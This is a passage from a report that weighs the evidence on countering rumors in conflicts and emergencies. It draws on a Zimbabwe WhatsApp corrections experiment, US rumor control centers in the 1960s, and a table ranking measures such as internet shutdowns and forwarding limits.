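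The strongest experiment on sending corrections took place in Zimbabwe in 2020, when Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and Shelley Liu worked with a local civic group whose WhatsApp newsletter had about 27,000 subscribers. They randomly chose who would first receive messages correcting false claims about Covid-19, and surveyed 864 people before the rest received them. Knowledge of the virus was 0.26 standard deviations higher among those who had received the corrections.

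The researchers also tried to measure how many people broke the lockdown without asking them to admit it. Some people saw a short list of activities, others saw the same list with breaking the lockdown added, and each person reported only how many items applied to them. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who had broken the lockdown. The estimated share was 30 percentage points lower among people who had received the corrections.

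That is the best evidence among these studies that a correction can change behavior, but the estimate is very uncertain. If people's answers typically vary by about one item, splitting 864 people into four groups gives a margin of error of about 27 points either way. Only 3% of subscribers answered the survey, and they had chosen to receive news from a source they presumably trusted. They also had weeks to act on the advice, whereas a family with an evacuation warning may have minutes.

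Aid groups have used similar methods in emergencies. During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, the media charity Internews ran a service called DeySay. Health workers and volunteers texted in the rumors they heard, and staff looked for patterns and sent radio stations and aid workers a regular bulletin with accurate answers. Aid groups usually measure such work by the number of rumors collected or people reached. No published trial seems to have tested whether this work changes where people go.

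In April 2019, hundreds of migrants gathered at a camp near Thessaloniki, Greece, after anonymous posts claimed that the northern border would open. The migration minister called the claim a lie, but by then people had already travelled with their children and tents, and some fought with police who blocked the road. Many later went back. A service that had found and answered the posts a few days earlier might have saved some of them the journey, though many who had waited years in Greece had reason to hope.

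American cities ran telephone rumor-checking services long before social media. Chicago opened a rumor control center in July 1967, with ten phone lines and direct connections to the police and the mayor's office. By the end of the decade about 100 cities had one. Manuel Salinas, a federal mediator, recalled that people would call to ask whether fifty cars were really coming down the highway, and staff would find out and tell them.

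A national commission on the riots of 1967 concluded that rumors significantly worsened tension and disorder in more than 65% of the cases it studied. This gave cities a reason to open rumor centers but didn't show that the centers worked. According to a history of the federal agency that supported them, the centers limited chaos. But in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, Chicago had one of its worst riots even though its center was already open. That riot followed a true report, which a rumor center could only have confirmed. Cities with and without centers differed in too many other ways for riot figures alone to show how much the centers helped.

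### Ranking the evidence from conflicts

The following table ranks the measures by the strength of the available evidence on their effects in wars or divided societies, strongest first. A high rank does not mean that a measure works.

| Measure | Best evidence from a conflict or divided society | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet shutdowns | Daily records from Syria and India | Violence | More violence around shutdowns, cause uncertain |
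| Paying people to leave a platform | Randomized experiment in Bosnia | Attitudes | Worse opinion of other groups |
| Crowd-written notes | Checks of X posts in two wars | Spread | Most false posts had no note |
| Local rumor checking | Surveys in the Tana Delta | Self-reported checking | Improved, with no comparison area |
| Emergency moderation by Meta | Company totals and reviewed cases | Posts removed or labelled | Serious misses and mistaken removals |
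| Forwarding limits | None (simulation of election groups) | Spread | Slower, but not stopped |

The ranking would change outside war. Corrections from a trusted group would be near the top, based on the Zimbabwe experiment, and the evidence on how notes affect reposts is stronger than any evidence on forwarding limits.

None of these measures has been shown to prevent flight or violence in a conflict. The German outages come closest to showing that less access to a platform can reduce violence, but they happened in peacetime, and cutting access during a war would also block true warnings. The most promising signs come from people who dealt with one false report directly, such as the protesters in Jamshedpur who exposed the kidnapping message and the municipality in Jounieh that dismissed the threat to the hotel. The Jounieh denial came too late to prevent an evacuation but probably shortened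 it.
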